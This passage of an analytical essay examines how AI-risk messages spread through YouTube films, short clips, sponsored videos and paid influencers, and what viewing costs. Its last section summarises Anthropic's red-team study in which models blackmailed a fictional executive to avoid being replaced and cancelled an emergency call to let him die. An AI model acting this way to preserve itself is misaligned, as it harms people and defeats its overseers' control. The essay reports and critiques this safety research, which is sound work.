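Topic is a more likely explanation for the difference. The first film retold a scenario that people were already discussing, and it was about the fate of everyone. The second was about one chatbot's scandal and involved Elon Musk. Some commenters thought it was too hard on him, and others thought it was too soft. The word "Hitler" may also have limited the film's distribution. The team believed the film had enough votes to appear on a YouTube promotional leaderboard, but it did not appear there. There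 was no other clear sign of suppression.

The first film also had better timing. It came out in July 2025 and had about three months longer to collect views. The second film launched after a drop in recorded views that began around 10 August. Geerling (2025) reported in *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* that many technology channels recorded far fewer views from desktop computers from about that date. YouTubers disagreed about whether the cause was the season, weaker videos or something on YouTube's side.

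Chance probably also played a part. The first film beat its forecast by so much that the second was likely to draw a smaller audience even if it was just as good.

After the second film, promotion by a popular creator looks less likely to explain high view counts. Hank Green, whose *SciShow* audience is many times larger than the 80,000 Hours channel's, urged his followers to watch the film twice. The team saw no noticeable jump in views, though many new subscribers said they came because of him.

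### Cheap films and expensive ones

Robert Miles shows that a creator can be influential without cinematic production. For most of his channel's history, his videos have largely shown him explaining an idea to a camera, with simple graphics. Many people who now work on AI safety say they came to the subject through his videos. They are a small and unusual group, and their accounts leave out people who heard of the field through Miles and then ignored it. But they suggest that a clear explanation can hold the attention of the viewers most likely to act on it.

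Rational Animations makes high-quality animated films. They need writers, artists and animators, and can show things no camera could record, such as an alien civilisation or the inside of an imagined machine. Animation of this quality may be necessary for some ideas, but it has not reliably produced hits.

The clearest case of packaging mattering more than production is the Species video that took off after Drew Spartz changed its title. The film was the same, so better shooting or editing cannot explain its success. A simultaneous surge of interest in the topic could also have helped. YouTube says a new title can increase views when it changes how viewers respond, but also that old videos often gain views again when their subject becomes popular.

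Poor production can still do harm. In *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz played people the same recordings of scientists' talks and radio interviews in good or bad audio quality. Listeners who got the bad audio thought less of both the research and the researcher. A warning that many people already find far-fetched can hardly risk losing more credibility. A decent microphone would fix this problem, however, and the experiment is not evidence that cinema cameras or rented studios help.

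Judging from these cases, good sound and a clear picture are probably worth having for almost any AI-risk video. The benefit of extra polish is unproven, and a better title or topic may bring more viewers for less effort. The 80,000 Hours team might reasonably disagree, because YouTube videos compete with the videos shown beside them, and if viewers choose the best-looking one, a slight advantage could produce a much larger audience. Spartz has argued that a video 10 per cent better than its competitors may get ten times as many views. His claim fits the uneven distribution of hits, but luck and topic would produce the same pattern.

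### Stories and explanations

Researchers have tested storytelling more carefully than production quality. A 2021 meta-analysis by Raymond Mar and colleagues, *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, combined more than 75 samples totaling over 33,000 participants and found that people understood stories more easily than essays and remembered them better. That is a good reason to use stories to explain AI risk, which involves many unfamiliar ideas.

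Stories have a smaller advantage in persuasion. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Fuyuan Shen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 25 comparisons and found a very small average correlation, about 0.06, between using a narrative and persuasion. Audio and video narratives had an effect, but printed ones had no significant effect.

An experiment on film comes closer to what AI-risk communicators do. For *Narrative versus Nonnarrative* (2013), Sheila Murphy and colleagues made two films with the same information about cervical cancer, one a fictional story and the other a conventional factual film. They surveyed 758 women before and after each watched one of the films. The story did more to improve knowledge and attitudes. Its characters were Latina, and Mexican American women felt the most absorbed in it and identified most strongly with the characters. If that carries over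 to AI risk, a story about engineers in San Francisco may work best on people who identify with those engineers.

Health research is an imperfect guide to communicating catastrophic AI risk. A woman who watches a film about cervical cancer can book a test the next day, but it is much less obvious what a viewer of the *AI 2027* film should do. Participants in experiments also usually watch the whole film, so the results don't show whether a story keeps people watching to find out what happens. That may be a story's main benefit on YouTube, where viewers can leave at any moment.

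A story can also leave too little room for the reasoning it is meant to convey. Matt Reardon criticised the *AI 2027* film mainly for not making an argument, and the team reported that he thought the MechaHitler film did better on this. After watching a vivid scenario in which machines escape control, viewers may remember the plot without knowing why anyone thinks it likely, and have no answer when a friend calls it science fiction. The team now looks for stories it can attach technical points to, which seems a sensible compromise.

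### What each format can carry

Formats differ in how much of the argument they can hold and in who is willing to spend the time:

| Format | Time it asks for | What it can convey | Whom it tends to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clip | Under a minute or so | One claim, an emotion or a striking fact | Younger people, including many who were not looking for the subject |
| YouTube film | 10 to 40 minutes | A story or one chain of reasoning | People interested in science, technology or the news |
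| Long podcast | One to several hours | Objections, uncertainty and a speaker's character | Regular listeners who already trust the host |
| Book | Several hours | The full argument, with replies to critics | Committed readers, journalists and officials |
| Documentary for cinema or streaming | About 90 minutes | Several viewpoints and an emotional arc | Few people in cinemas, and possibly a general audience at home |

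Michaël Trazzi, who earlier directed a documentary about the failed California AI safety bill SB 1047, has published unusually detailed numbers for short clips. He cuts them from interviews with people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. In August 2025 he asked donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, to fund daily posts on TikTok and YouTube. He hoped for 500,000 views a week at best. In the first four weeks he got about 5 million, or 1.25 million a week.

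A few clips brought in much of that audience. In the first fortnight, 1.2 million of the 2.6 million views came from one interview extract in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, talked about AI agents and systems that improve themselves. A clip of Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that everyone would die had 68,000 views.

The clips that explained the danger were rarely the most popular. Before the grant, Trazzi sorted some of his best-performing clips by how directly they dealt with AI safety. A clip about Anthropic's blackmail experiment had 176,000 views, and one of Daniel Kokotajlo on a fast takeoff (a rapid jump in AI capabilities) had 55,000. A clip of Altman on chatbots that flatter their users had 400,000, and one of him on ChatGPT conversations turning up in lawsuits had 600,000. Trazzi chose these few examples, but they show why a creator's total views can greatly overstate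 how many people heard about catastrophic risk.

Trazzi intended the broader clips to draw people in, expecting some to go on to clips about safety, then to his profile, and finally to links where they could learn more or get involved. Nathan Metzger, a commenter who supported the project, noted that none of the most-watched clips included a call to action. Austin Chen, who gave Trazzi a small amount of money, wondered how far anyone can shape a message by selecting other people's words. Trazzi replied that he was amplifying original work whose creators lacked the time or skill to package it.

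No public figures show how many viewers completed Trazzi's path, but follower numbers give a hint. In the project's second fortnight, he gained about 3,600 followers from 1.2 million views on TikTok, or three per thousand. The *AI 2027* film gained 22 subscribers per thousand views, about seven times the rate, but the comparison is only suggestive because following an account means different things on the two platforms.

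The gap in watch time is larger. If each of Trazzi's 5 million views had lasted a minute, they would total about 83,000 hours. The MechaHitler film had about half as many views but five times that watch time.

Whether those extra hours are worth more depends on how quickly the value of each minute declines. Abramovitch and Chen's quality-adjusted viewer-minute gives the fortieth minute the same weight as the first. One critic said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction (200 million viewer-minutes) than 4 million watch for an hour (240 million), since a good introduction puts the most important points first. A defender of the measure was unsure about that choice but would clearly prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour (at least 300 million) to the two-minute introduction, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

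By one creator's estimate, advertisers pay between a tenth and a hundredth as much for a view of a short clip as for a view of a longer YouTube video. The difference in viewing time would explain a tenfold gap, or about that, but a hundredfold gap would mean that a minute of a short clip influences people much less than a minute of a longer video.

The formats also support each other. Trazzi spends five or six hours a day listening to podcasts for usable moments, so a long interview that few people finish can supply a clip that a million see. Short clips are good for making people aware of the subject, and films for explaining why anyone believes in the danger. Podcasts and books can then answer objections.

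### An experiment on production quality

An experiment could separate the effect of production quality from everything else that varied between the 80,000 Hours films. The makers would record the same script twice with the same presenter, once with a webcam and simple graphics and once with a full crew. Both versions would have the same length, title and thumbnail. Researchers would randomly assign viewers to a version, let them stop at any point, and measure how long they watched, what they understood and, some weeks later, what they remembered and believed.

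If the researchers also compared a story with a plain explanation, they could see whether polish helps one more than the other. They would need perhaps a dozen scripts on different topics, because a result from one script might not hold for others. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent in the share of viewers who finish, they would need about 1,400 viewers for each version, which is affordable in an online study.

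Testing whether polish brings more viewers on YouTube would be much harder. YouTube's testing tool compares titles and thumbnails but cannot show different viewers different films under the same listing. Researchers would have to randomly assign many separate films to cheap or costly production and compare their views, which vary widely. If a typical film's views differed from the median by a factor of about six, detecting a doubling of views would take roughly 220 films. At the 80,000 Hours team's pace of about ten weeks per film, one team would need 42 years, so a funder would have to spread the trial across dozens of creators.

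## Who carries the message, and what attention costs

An organisation that wants to warn people about AI can build its own audience or pay a creator who already has one. ControlAI has tried both. It got about 8,000 views on its own channel and well over a million on each of two paid videos.

### Building an audience and borrowing one

ControlAI's figures exaggerate the advantage of using other people's channels, because the group probably put little effort into its own. It worked mainly through outside creators, and ControlAI (2026) counted 14 videos with them between December 2024 and January 2026. Those creators had more than 20 million subscribers in total, though people who subscribe to several of them are counted more than once. By contrast, 80,000 Hours had a hit on its own new channel, AI in Context, with the channel's first video, the *AI 2027* film.

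Sponsorship is common on YouTube. Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025) reported 65,759 sponsored videos in the first half of that year, with 19.1 billion views, an average of about 290,000 each. The most frequent sponsor, the news app Ground News, bought 1,863 placements in that period. ControlAI buys far fewer, but its collaboration with 1.6 million views had more than five times the average.

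Drew Spartz of the Species channel gave typical prices in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's post. YouTube's ads bring in roughly $3 to $10 per 1,000 views of a long video, and sponsors usually pay five to ten times that rate. He estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that sponsoring a video with a million views costs $30,000 to $70,000. A one-minute ad in that video would buy 14 to 33 viewer-minutes per dollar if nobody skipped it. If the whole video were about AI risk and people watched four minutes on average, the same fee would buy 57 to 133 viewer-minutes per dollar. A creator would probably charge more for a whole video, and ControlAI does not appear to have published what it paid.

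Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber, may have got most of his watch time on somebody else's channel. His own channel had about 46 million viewer-minutes in September 2025, and he estimated that his videos for Computerphile, a channel about computer science, had another 97 million, or about two-thirds of the total.

The drawback is that the audience still belongs to the creator. After a sponsored episode, the creator goes back to other subjects, and the sponsor has to pay again to reach its viewers. The *AI 2027* film, by contrast, left 80,000 Hours with subscribers who might watch its next film. ControlAI does have its own mailing list of more than 200,000 people, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* If many of them signed up after a sponsored video, the fees bought more than a single viewing, but no published figures show how many did.

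A sponsor can also pay for viewers who already know the argument. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* mentions a ControlAI collaboration with Rational Animations that had 1.4 million views in September 2025. This may be the same video that had 1.6 million the following April. Rational Animations had been making films about AI risk for years, so ControlAI may have paid to warn many people who had heard the warning before. *SciShow*, with its general science audience, was a better choice for reaching new people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that advocates mostly approach science educators and people who already post about AI, such as Catherine Goetze, who posts TikTok videos with tips on using AI.

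### Training and funding new messengers

The Frame Fellowship began after Mox, a San Francisco workspace run by the crowdfunding site Manifund, calculated that a dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 viewer-minutes. Mox called this "attention arbitrage" in its pitch and proposed a three-month programme for twenty creators. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* describes the idea as a version of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, for people who make TikToks.

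The first cohort, from January to March 2026, was smaller and shorter, with 11 fellows selected from more than 150 applicants for an eight-week program. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Akshyae Singh reported that the fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Many fellows' audiences grew between two and twelve times. Sixty per cent of fellows later got funding or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI.

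These results are encouraging but hard to judge. The fellows were experienced creators who would have got some views anyway, and Singh gave no budget, so the cost per view of the seven million can't be calculated. Rapid growth can also start from a low base, and two of the fellows he quoted had 6,000 and 25,000 followers. The later contracts came from organisations that already wanted to spread warnings about AI, so they are better evidence of demand within the field than among viewers.

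*The Frame Fellowship* advertised benefits including flights, housing, meals and a stipend. One accepted fellow still asked donors on Manifund for help with travel, accommodation and living costs, so the package may not have covered everyone's needs. Fellows told Singh that eight weeks was too short, and he extended the next programme to ten. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* announced a second cohort of 14 in August 2026. The organisers looked for past engagement with AI safety, among other qualities. That should help with accuracy, but it favours people already in the circles the fellowship wants to reach beyond.

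The Future of Life Institute's media accelerator pays creators without moving them to San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on it. At Spartz's prices, that would sponsor one to three videos a month with a million views each. The institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* seeks creators with a following or an idea for reaching new people, especially those willing to cover AI safety regularly. Regular coverage would address the main weakness of a single sponsored episode. In September 2026, the institute prioritized content about the race to replace human workers, harmful incidents and loss of control. It has also funded storytelling outside the accelerator, including through a $250,000 grant for the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

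A cheaper plan is to pay many small creators. Singh asked donors on Manifund for $55,000 to fund about 275 videos by 100 creators, or $200 a video. He projected 11 to 14 million views at $3.90 to $5 per 1,000, compared with $10 to $30 for conventional advertising. At the time, he was overseeing ten creators with just over a million views between them. His projection assumed that a group ten times as large would get at least as many views per person, although the best and most willing creators were presumably among the first ten.

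### Whether viewers trust a paid messenger

Sponsors pay creators partly for their viewers' trust, and telling viewers about the payment can reduce that trust. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020), by Martin Eisend and colleagues, pooled experiments comparing people who were told that a company had paid for what they saw with people who were not. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise an advertisement and resist it. They also thought less of the brand and found the source less credible.

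Those experiments mostly concern products, so they are only a rough guide to AI-risk videos. ControlAI has nothing to sell, and viewers may forgive a nonprofit for paying a science channel to cover a subject the channel might have covered anyway. Or they may suspect propaganda, which would hurt trust more than an ordinary advertisement would. Researchers could test this by showing people the same AI-risk video with and without a notice of who paid for it, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

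The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform. This is probably safer than hiding the payments, even if disclosure reduces trust somewhat. A group caught hiding its payments harms both itself and the creator, and gives opponents a reason to doubt every other creator who raises the subject.

Hank Green is the most prominent person to have delivered a paid warning about AI, and he is not convinced of its most extreme version. Asked about the *SciShow* episode, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", adding that he was a very optimistic person. He also said he takes the whole range of views seriously and wants his audience to hear them. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders, and with a co-author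 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A messenger with doubts may be more persuasive than an activist, since viewers have less reason to think he is promoting a cause. But that works only if his doubts are clear in the video. If viewers learn afterwards that a host thinks the worst outcome is silly, they may conclude that he read out a warning for money.

The message can also weaken as it is passed on. In fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down*, a critic noticed that Green read the one-sentence expert statement of 2023 almost verbatim but omitted the word "extinction". The omission could have been a slip, an editor's choice or Green's own caution. By this account, the sponsor paid to publicise the danger, but viewers heard a weaker warning than the one the experts had signed.

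Other critics attacked the sponsor. A video called *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* investigates ControlAI and treats extinction risk as industry propaganda that distracts people from disinformation and regulation. The charge is odd, since ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but it shows that even nonprofit sponsors can attract suspicion.

Green's credibility suffered in the summer of 2026 for a different reason. He has about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube channels (Fortune, 2026), and some noticed that he had used "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase typical of chatbots. He apologised and said he would produce less. Scientific American reported that a chatbot had not written the line, but that Green was concerned about how heavily he had come to rely on AI earlier in the process. Nobody has measured whether this changed what viewers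 thought of the *SciShow* episode. Sponsors still take on this kind of risk, because a video stays online under its creator's name whatever the creator does next.

### Creators paid by the AI industry

The AI industry has used paid creators too. In October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, an offshoot of the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future. The group planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal AI rules in place of state ones. Citation Needed, which tracks the network's money, notes that the law does not require Build American AI to disclose its donors.

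*The Influence Machine*, a commentary on a WIRED investigation, reports that in April 2026 the marketing agency SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. Build American AI supplied the brief, which included sample scripts about China taking American jobs. One script ended with the speaker declaring support for "Team USA". The agency sought out women who post about family and lifestyle and whose audiences lean left. The videos did not disclose who had paid for them. IBTimes UK, which also summarised WIRED's findings, described the campaign as secret.

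The scripts promote American AI and warn about Chinese AI, and the quoted parts do not mention extinction. They still undercut the AI safety groups' message, because viewers who believe America must win an AI race have a reason to oppose slowing down. There appears to be no public count of the influencers who accepted or the people who watched.

The industry can easily outspend AI safety groups. The Future of Life Institute's planned $100,000 a month would pay for 20 videos a month at SM4's price. Leading the Future has raised or secured commitments of more than $140 million, and 1 per cent of that would pay for 280 videos. The choice of messenger may matter as much as the money. SM4 was looking for people whose followers had no reason to expect a message from the AI industry, while AI safety groups have mostly gone to science and technology channels.

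### The price of a viewer-minute

Abramovitch and Chen wanted donors to be able to compare such projects, as charity evaluators compare the cost of preventing malaria. Their measure, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), multiplies the total minutes that people watched by three weights:

| Weight | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | How much it matters to reach these viewers | 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, usually between 1 and 10 |
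| Fidelity | How well the video conveys an important message | 1 for an average Robert Miles video, and 0.5 if two minutes of the video are worth one of his |
| Alignment | How close the message is to the one the evaluator wants | From −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match |

Dividing QAVM by cost gives QAVM per dollar. The cost includes unpaid work at a market wage, because otherwise a creator could raise the score by working for nothing. A video can also have a negative score. Someone who wants AI development to slow down would give a negative alignment weight to a video promoting faster development, and each view would lower the score further.

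The *AI 2027* film is a convenient example because 80,000 Hours published its watch time, so there is no need to estimate the minutes. The film cost about $160,000, including staff time, and people watched 1.4 million hours of it:

1,400,000 hours × 60 = 84,000,000 viewer-minutes

84,000,000 ÷ $160,000 = 525 viewer-minutes per dollar

An hour of viewing therefore cost about 11 cents. Suppose an evaluator gives the film hypothetical weights of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.8 for alignment. These multiply to 1.6, so the film scores 840 QAVM per dollar. A more sceptical evaluator who halves each weight gets 105, one-eighth as much, from the same viewing data.

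Abramovitch and Chen compared AI safety channels with the price of advertising. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement cost $8 million in 2025 and reached 120 million people, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting a YouTube video costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds of viewing, which is also about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. They calculated that paying people the average world income of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10.

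Commenters added two estimates. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works mainly with newspapers and magazines, calculated 254 minutes per dollar, though he thought the circulation figures he used might be too high. Another commenter estimated 228 minutes per dollar for *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd, by assuming that people watched a third of it and that it cost $20,000, the amount of the prize it won.

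| What the money pays for | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* film | 525 |
| Existential Risk Observatory's media work | 254 |
| *Writing Doom* | 228 |
| MechaHitler film | 144 |
| One-minute sponsor's advertisement, at Spartz's prices | 14 to 33 |
| Wages for watching, at the average world income | 10 |
| Super Bowl advertisement or promoted YouTube video | About 8 |

The gap between 525 and 8 viewer-minutes per dollar overstates the film's advantage, even though the advertising figures leave out production costs, which would lower them further. An advertiser knows roughly how many people a given sum will reach, but 80,000 Hours could not know in advance that its film would be a hit. The team had expected 50,000 views at most. With the same average viewing time, that many views would have produced 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, less than half as many as a Super Bowl advertisement.

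### How the scores changed after publication

Creators began correcting Abramovitch and Chen's figures soon after publication. Michaël Trazzi found his TikTok clips listed at 18 per dollar. He said Abramovitch's estimate of their watch time, which was based on view counts, was about ten times too low. He also disputed the listed cost of $24,000, since he had done four weeks of work on his grant at $2,000 a week. He used $8,000 instead and got 389 per dollar.

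Abramovitch rejected the lower cost. Trazzi had been posting for thirteen weeks, and Abramovitch counted the unpaid weeks before the grant at the same rate, which brought the total to $26,000. Trazzi then added up his viewing data for the whole period and found 4.15 million minutes, or 160 minutes per dollar. His score had gone from 18 to 389 to 160, although no one had changed their mind about the quality of his clips.

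The disagreement about quality was just as large. Although Trazzi first called his figures quality-adjusted, they appear to be plain viewer-minutes. Abramovitch and Chen gave his clips a combined weight of 0.1, which would reduce 160 to 16. Trazzi argued for a weight of 1, pointing out that 61 per cent of his TikTok audience was over 35 and that most of his watch time came from clips longer than a minute. Abramovitch thought clips of other people's podcasts conveyed a message poorly. Trazzi had at first rated his clips' fidelity at 0.9 but halved that after a commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok absorb so much.

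Robert Miles had a similar complaint. Abramovitch had estimated that Miles's videos cost $1 million and had 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles found that he had received only about $300,000, and he counted between 121 and 144 million viewer-minutes when he included Computerphile. He concluded that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12.5. One reply explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of his unpaid time. Even at that cost, his count of viewer-minutes would raise his cost-effectiveness about fourfold.

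The Future of Life Institute's podcast probably belonged much lower in the ranking. Abramovitch had credited the podcast with all 17 million views on the institute's channel, but most of those came from a few films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted about one million views for the podcast. At the listed cost of $500,000, that is 2 views per dollar instead of 34.

A different measure can also change the ranking. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, so he ranked ten channels by views per dollar, using the data before these corrections. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, six times as many as AI in Context in second place. When Dickens used the geometric mean of views and minutes instead, AI in Context came first and Trazzi fifth. The other nine channels kept almost the same order in both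 rankings, so the choice between views and minutes matters mainly for short clips.

The audience weight is also a problem for anyone trying to reach the general public. Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers a weight of 12, partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and all of them mentioned Miles first. He met about 46 of them at Mox and at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and he acknowledged a bias towards San Francisco and AI safety. He also said that he and Chen would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. That preference is reasonable for recruiting researchers, but for persuading voters the two viewers should count about equally, which would move channels with broad audiences up the ranking.

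Abramovitch replied that the analysis was a first attempt, that people should enter their own weights, and that it should not cause large shifts in funding. Chen said that they chose to publish early and take corrections in public because they were working on it only part-time. He was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of one QAVM. That confidence is hard to share, because the corrections changed the estimates for individual channels by factors of four to twenty. The broader finding is more reliable, since even Trazzi's lowest corrected figure, before the quality weights, is 20 times the advertising benchmark.

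None of this establishes what a viewer-minute is worth. By 80,000 Hours' conversion between watching and reading time, the *AI 2027* film's cost of 11 cents per hour watched is equivalent to between 33 cents and $33 per hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. 80,000 Hours considered even $33 good value compared with its other programmes. Trazzi objected to counting minutes at all and wanted to count what viewers did afterwards.

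### What more money would buy

All these scores are averages (total minutes divided by total cost), as Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged. A donor needs the marginal figure, the number of minutes the next dollar will add. The two 80,000 Hours films show how much the average and marginal figures can differ. After the first film, the channel's average was 525 viewer-minutes per dollar. The second film added only 144 per dollar, although it was a success by ordinary standards. A donor who funded the second film expecting the earlier average would have got about a quarter of that viewing.

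The list of channels also left out creators whose efforts collapsed or never found an audience. One commenter noted that an estimate for AI safety videos as a whole would have to include them. If four new channels each cost as much as the *AI 2027* film and attracted almost nobody, the average for the film and those channels together would be about 105, down from 525 for the film alone.

Some successful channels might not need donations. Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, had an estimated $750,000 in costs over two years and $500,000 in revenue. Abramovitch and Chen subtracted revenue from costs, which tripled the podcast's score. If revenue had been $749,000, the subtraction would have made the score 750 times as high, and if the podcast had broken even, they would have had to divide by zero. A donor who gave it another $100,000 might add no viewing, because the podcast could afford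 to make its episodes anyway.

By contrast, the host of Doom Debates, a show about AI risk, argued that measuring early results penalises new channels, which pay much of the cost of building an audience before they have one. He has a point, but any creator can promise future growth. Abramovitch left growth out of the scores but advised funders to consider it separately. They could, for example, fund a channel for a few months at a time and continue only if its audience grows.

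Whether extra money would buy more reach probably depends on how a funder spends it. Singh thinks the field is short of talented communicators, and the 80,000 Hours team has found that scriptwriting limits how many films it can make. Funders can pay to train and hire writers, but that is slow. New channels may also compete for the same viewers. Trazzi has the impression that people who watch AI safety content on YouTube subscribe to all the channels. If so, another channel would mostly add viewing time among existing viewers rather than reach new ones.

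Sponsored collaborations should be easier to expand, because thousands of creators already sell space in their videos, and the prices are more predictable than the cost of finding the next hit. But the creators with the most suitable audiences may agree first, and later ones may charge more, care less about the subject or refuse to make a whole video about extinction. If ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute published the fee and watch time for every video they paid for, donors could see whether later videos bought as much watch time per dollar as earlier ones.

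## Alarming claims and controversy

Drew Spartz's most popular video flopped at first. It covered an experiment in which Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, found that AI models would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he found deep in the research, and the video reached 10 million views. The heading of the video's source list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, looks like the earlier title, which supports part of his story.

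This video suggests that a more alarming claim attracts more people, but it is only one case, and the murder claim was newer as well as more alarming. The press had been covering the blackmail since May 2025, so people who ignored the first title may have thought they already knew the story. Many creators avoid words like "kill" because they think YouTube recommends violent material less. If YouTube does penalise such words, the penalty did not stop this video from attracting viewers.

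### Was "murder" fair to the experiment?

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies by putting them in charge of email at fictional firms. In the main blackmail test, each model had instructions to serve American interests. It then read emails revealing that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and would replace the model that afternoon with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs.

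In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, though its instructions were to cancel only false alarms. To exclude models that had misunderstood the situation, the researchers dropped any that cancelled the call in more than 1 per cent of runs when they had no conflict with Kyle. The ten remaining models cancelled the call in 59 per cent of runs on average. The rate was 94 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 65 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 7 per cent for GPT-4.5 and almost zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

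"Murder" is a reasonable word for what most of these models did in the simulation. The programmer Simon Willison wrote of "murdering the executive", though he called the scenario particularly contrived. Anthropic left this result out of the highlights but gave it its own section and chart, and Fortune (2025) reported it within days, so it was not very well hidden. Spartz's source list cites Newsweek for the claim.

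The video is less fair about the circumstances. The narrator opens by saying that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee", according to a transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025). He soon explains that researchers had staged the scenario, but people who saw only the title did not hear this explanation. If the video's click-through rate was in YouTube's usual range of 2 to 10 per cent, the title appeared 10 to 50 times for every view.

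Several of the narrator's other claims go further than the research:

| Claim in the video | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| The prompts were "totally neutral" and did not hint at blackmail | Nobody told the models to blackmail, but researchers kept revising the prompts to make harm more likely and implied that nothing else would work |
| Claude Sonnet tried to kill the employee over 90% of the time | Sonnet 3.6 did so in 93% of runs, Sonnet 4 in 22% and Sonnet 3.7 in almost none |
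| Claude blackmailed more when it believed the situation was real | It blackmailed more when it stated that the situation was real, and researchers could not tell what it believed |
| The "godfathers of AI" endorse the results | Anthropic mentions no such endorsement, and the source list dates its talks by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to 2024, before the experiment |

The claim about neutral prompts is the most misleading. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody senior was reachable in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Researchers closed off the alternatives to compare how often each model chose one particular harm. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has limits, but it cannot show how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over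 goals, no model blackmailed Kyle.

Claims about particular models also go out of date while the video stays online. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later used training to reduce the blackmail to nearly zero. It suggests that the older Claude may have taken the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had perfect scores on the test, but this doesn't prove they are safe, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure, including sabotaging code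 and assisting fraud. Someone who finds Spartz's video today will get an outdated idea of how readily Claude blackmails people, but the broader worry about AI agents remains.

### Bad news and clicks

The best evidence on alarming titles comes from Upworthy, a website that became famous for clickbait in the early 2010s. It showed visitors different headlines for the same story at random and recorded which ones they clicked. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent. The average rate was 1.39 per cent, so one extra negative word would get a headline shown a million times about 14,220 clicks instead of 13,900.

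An effect that small cannot explain how a flop became a hit, even if YouTube's ranking magnifies small differences. Besides, "blackmail" and "murder" are both negative words. The choice of negative words seems to matter more than their number. Four Upworthy headlines for the same story about a child and some cartoons each contained a negative word, but their click-through rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 per cent.

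Robertson and colleagues had also expected frightening words to increase clicks, but these words slightly reduced them. Sad words increased clicks, moral words reduced them, and angry words had no clear effect. Upworthy promoted itself as a source of positive news, so its readers may have disliked fear more than YouTube viewers do. Its headlines also drew fewer clicks over the years, perhaps because the style was no longer new. A channel that makes alarming claims every week might lose clicks for the same reason.

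These experiments measured only clicks. They are no evidence that readers believed the stories, or even that the headlines upset them.

### Outrage and sharing

People click in private, but they share in front of others, and different things seem to encourage sharing. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million posts on Facebook and Twitter by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted certain kinds of words in each post and estimated how the odds of sharing changed with each additional word:

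| Kind of word | Change in the odds of sharing |
|---|---|
| Names the opposing party or its politicians | +67% |
| Negative | +14% |
| Both moral and emotional, such as "hate" | +10% |
| Names the author's own side | No clear effect |
| Positive | −5% |

Posts about opponents also attracted many more "angry" reactions. But this was not an experiment, and the posts differed in more than their wording. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that President Trump had been impeached. "Trump" counted as the name of an opponent, but people may have shared the post because the impeachment was big news.

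*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers posts from around the time of the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility to the other side usually predicted engagement best, but immediately after a crisis on the poster's own side, solidarity with that side predicted it better.

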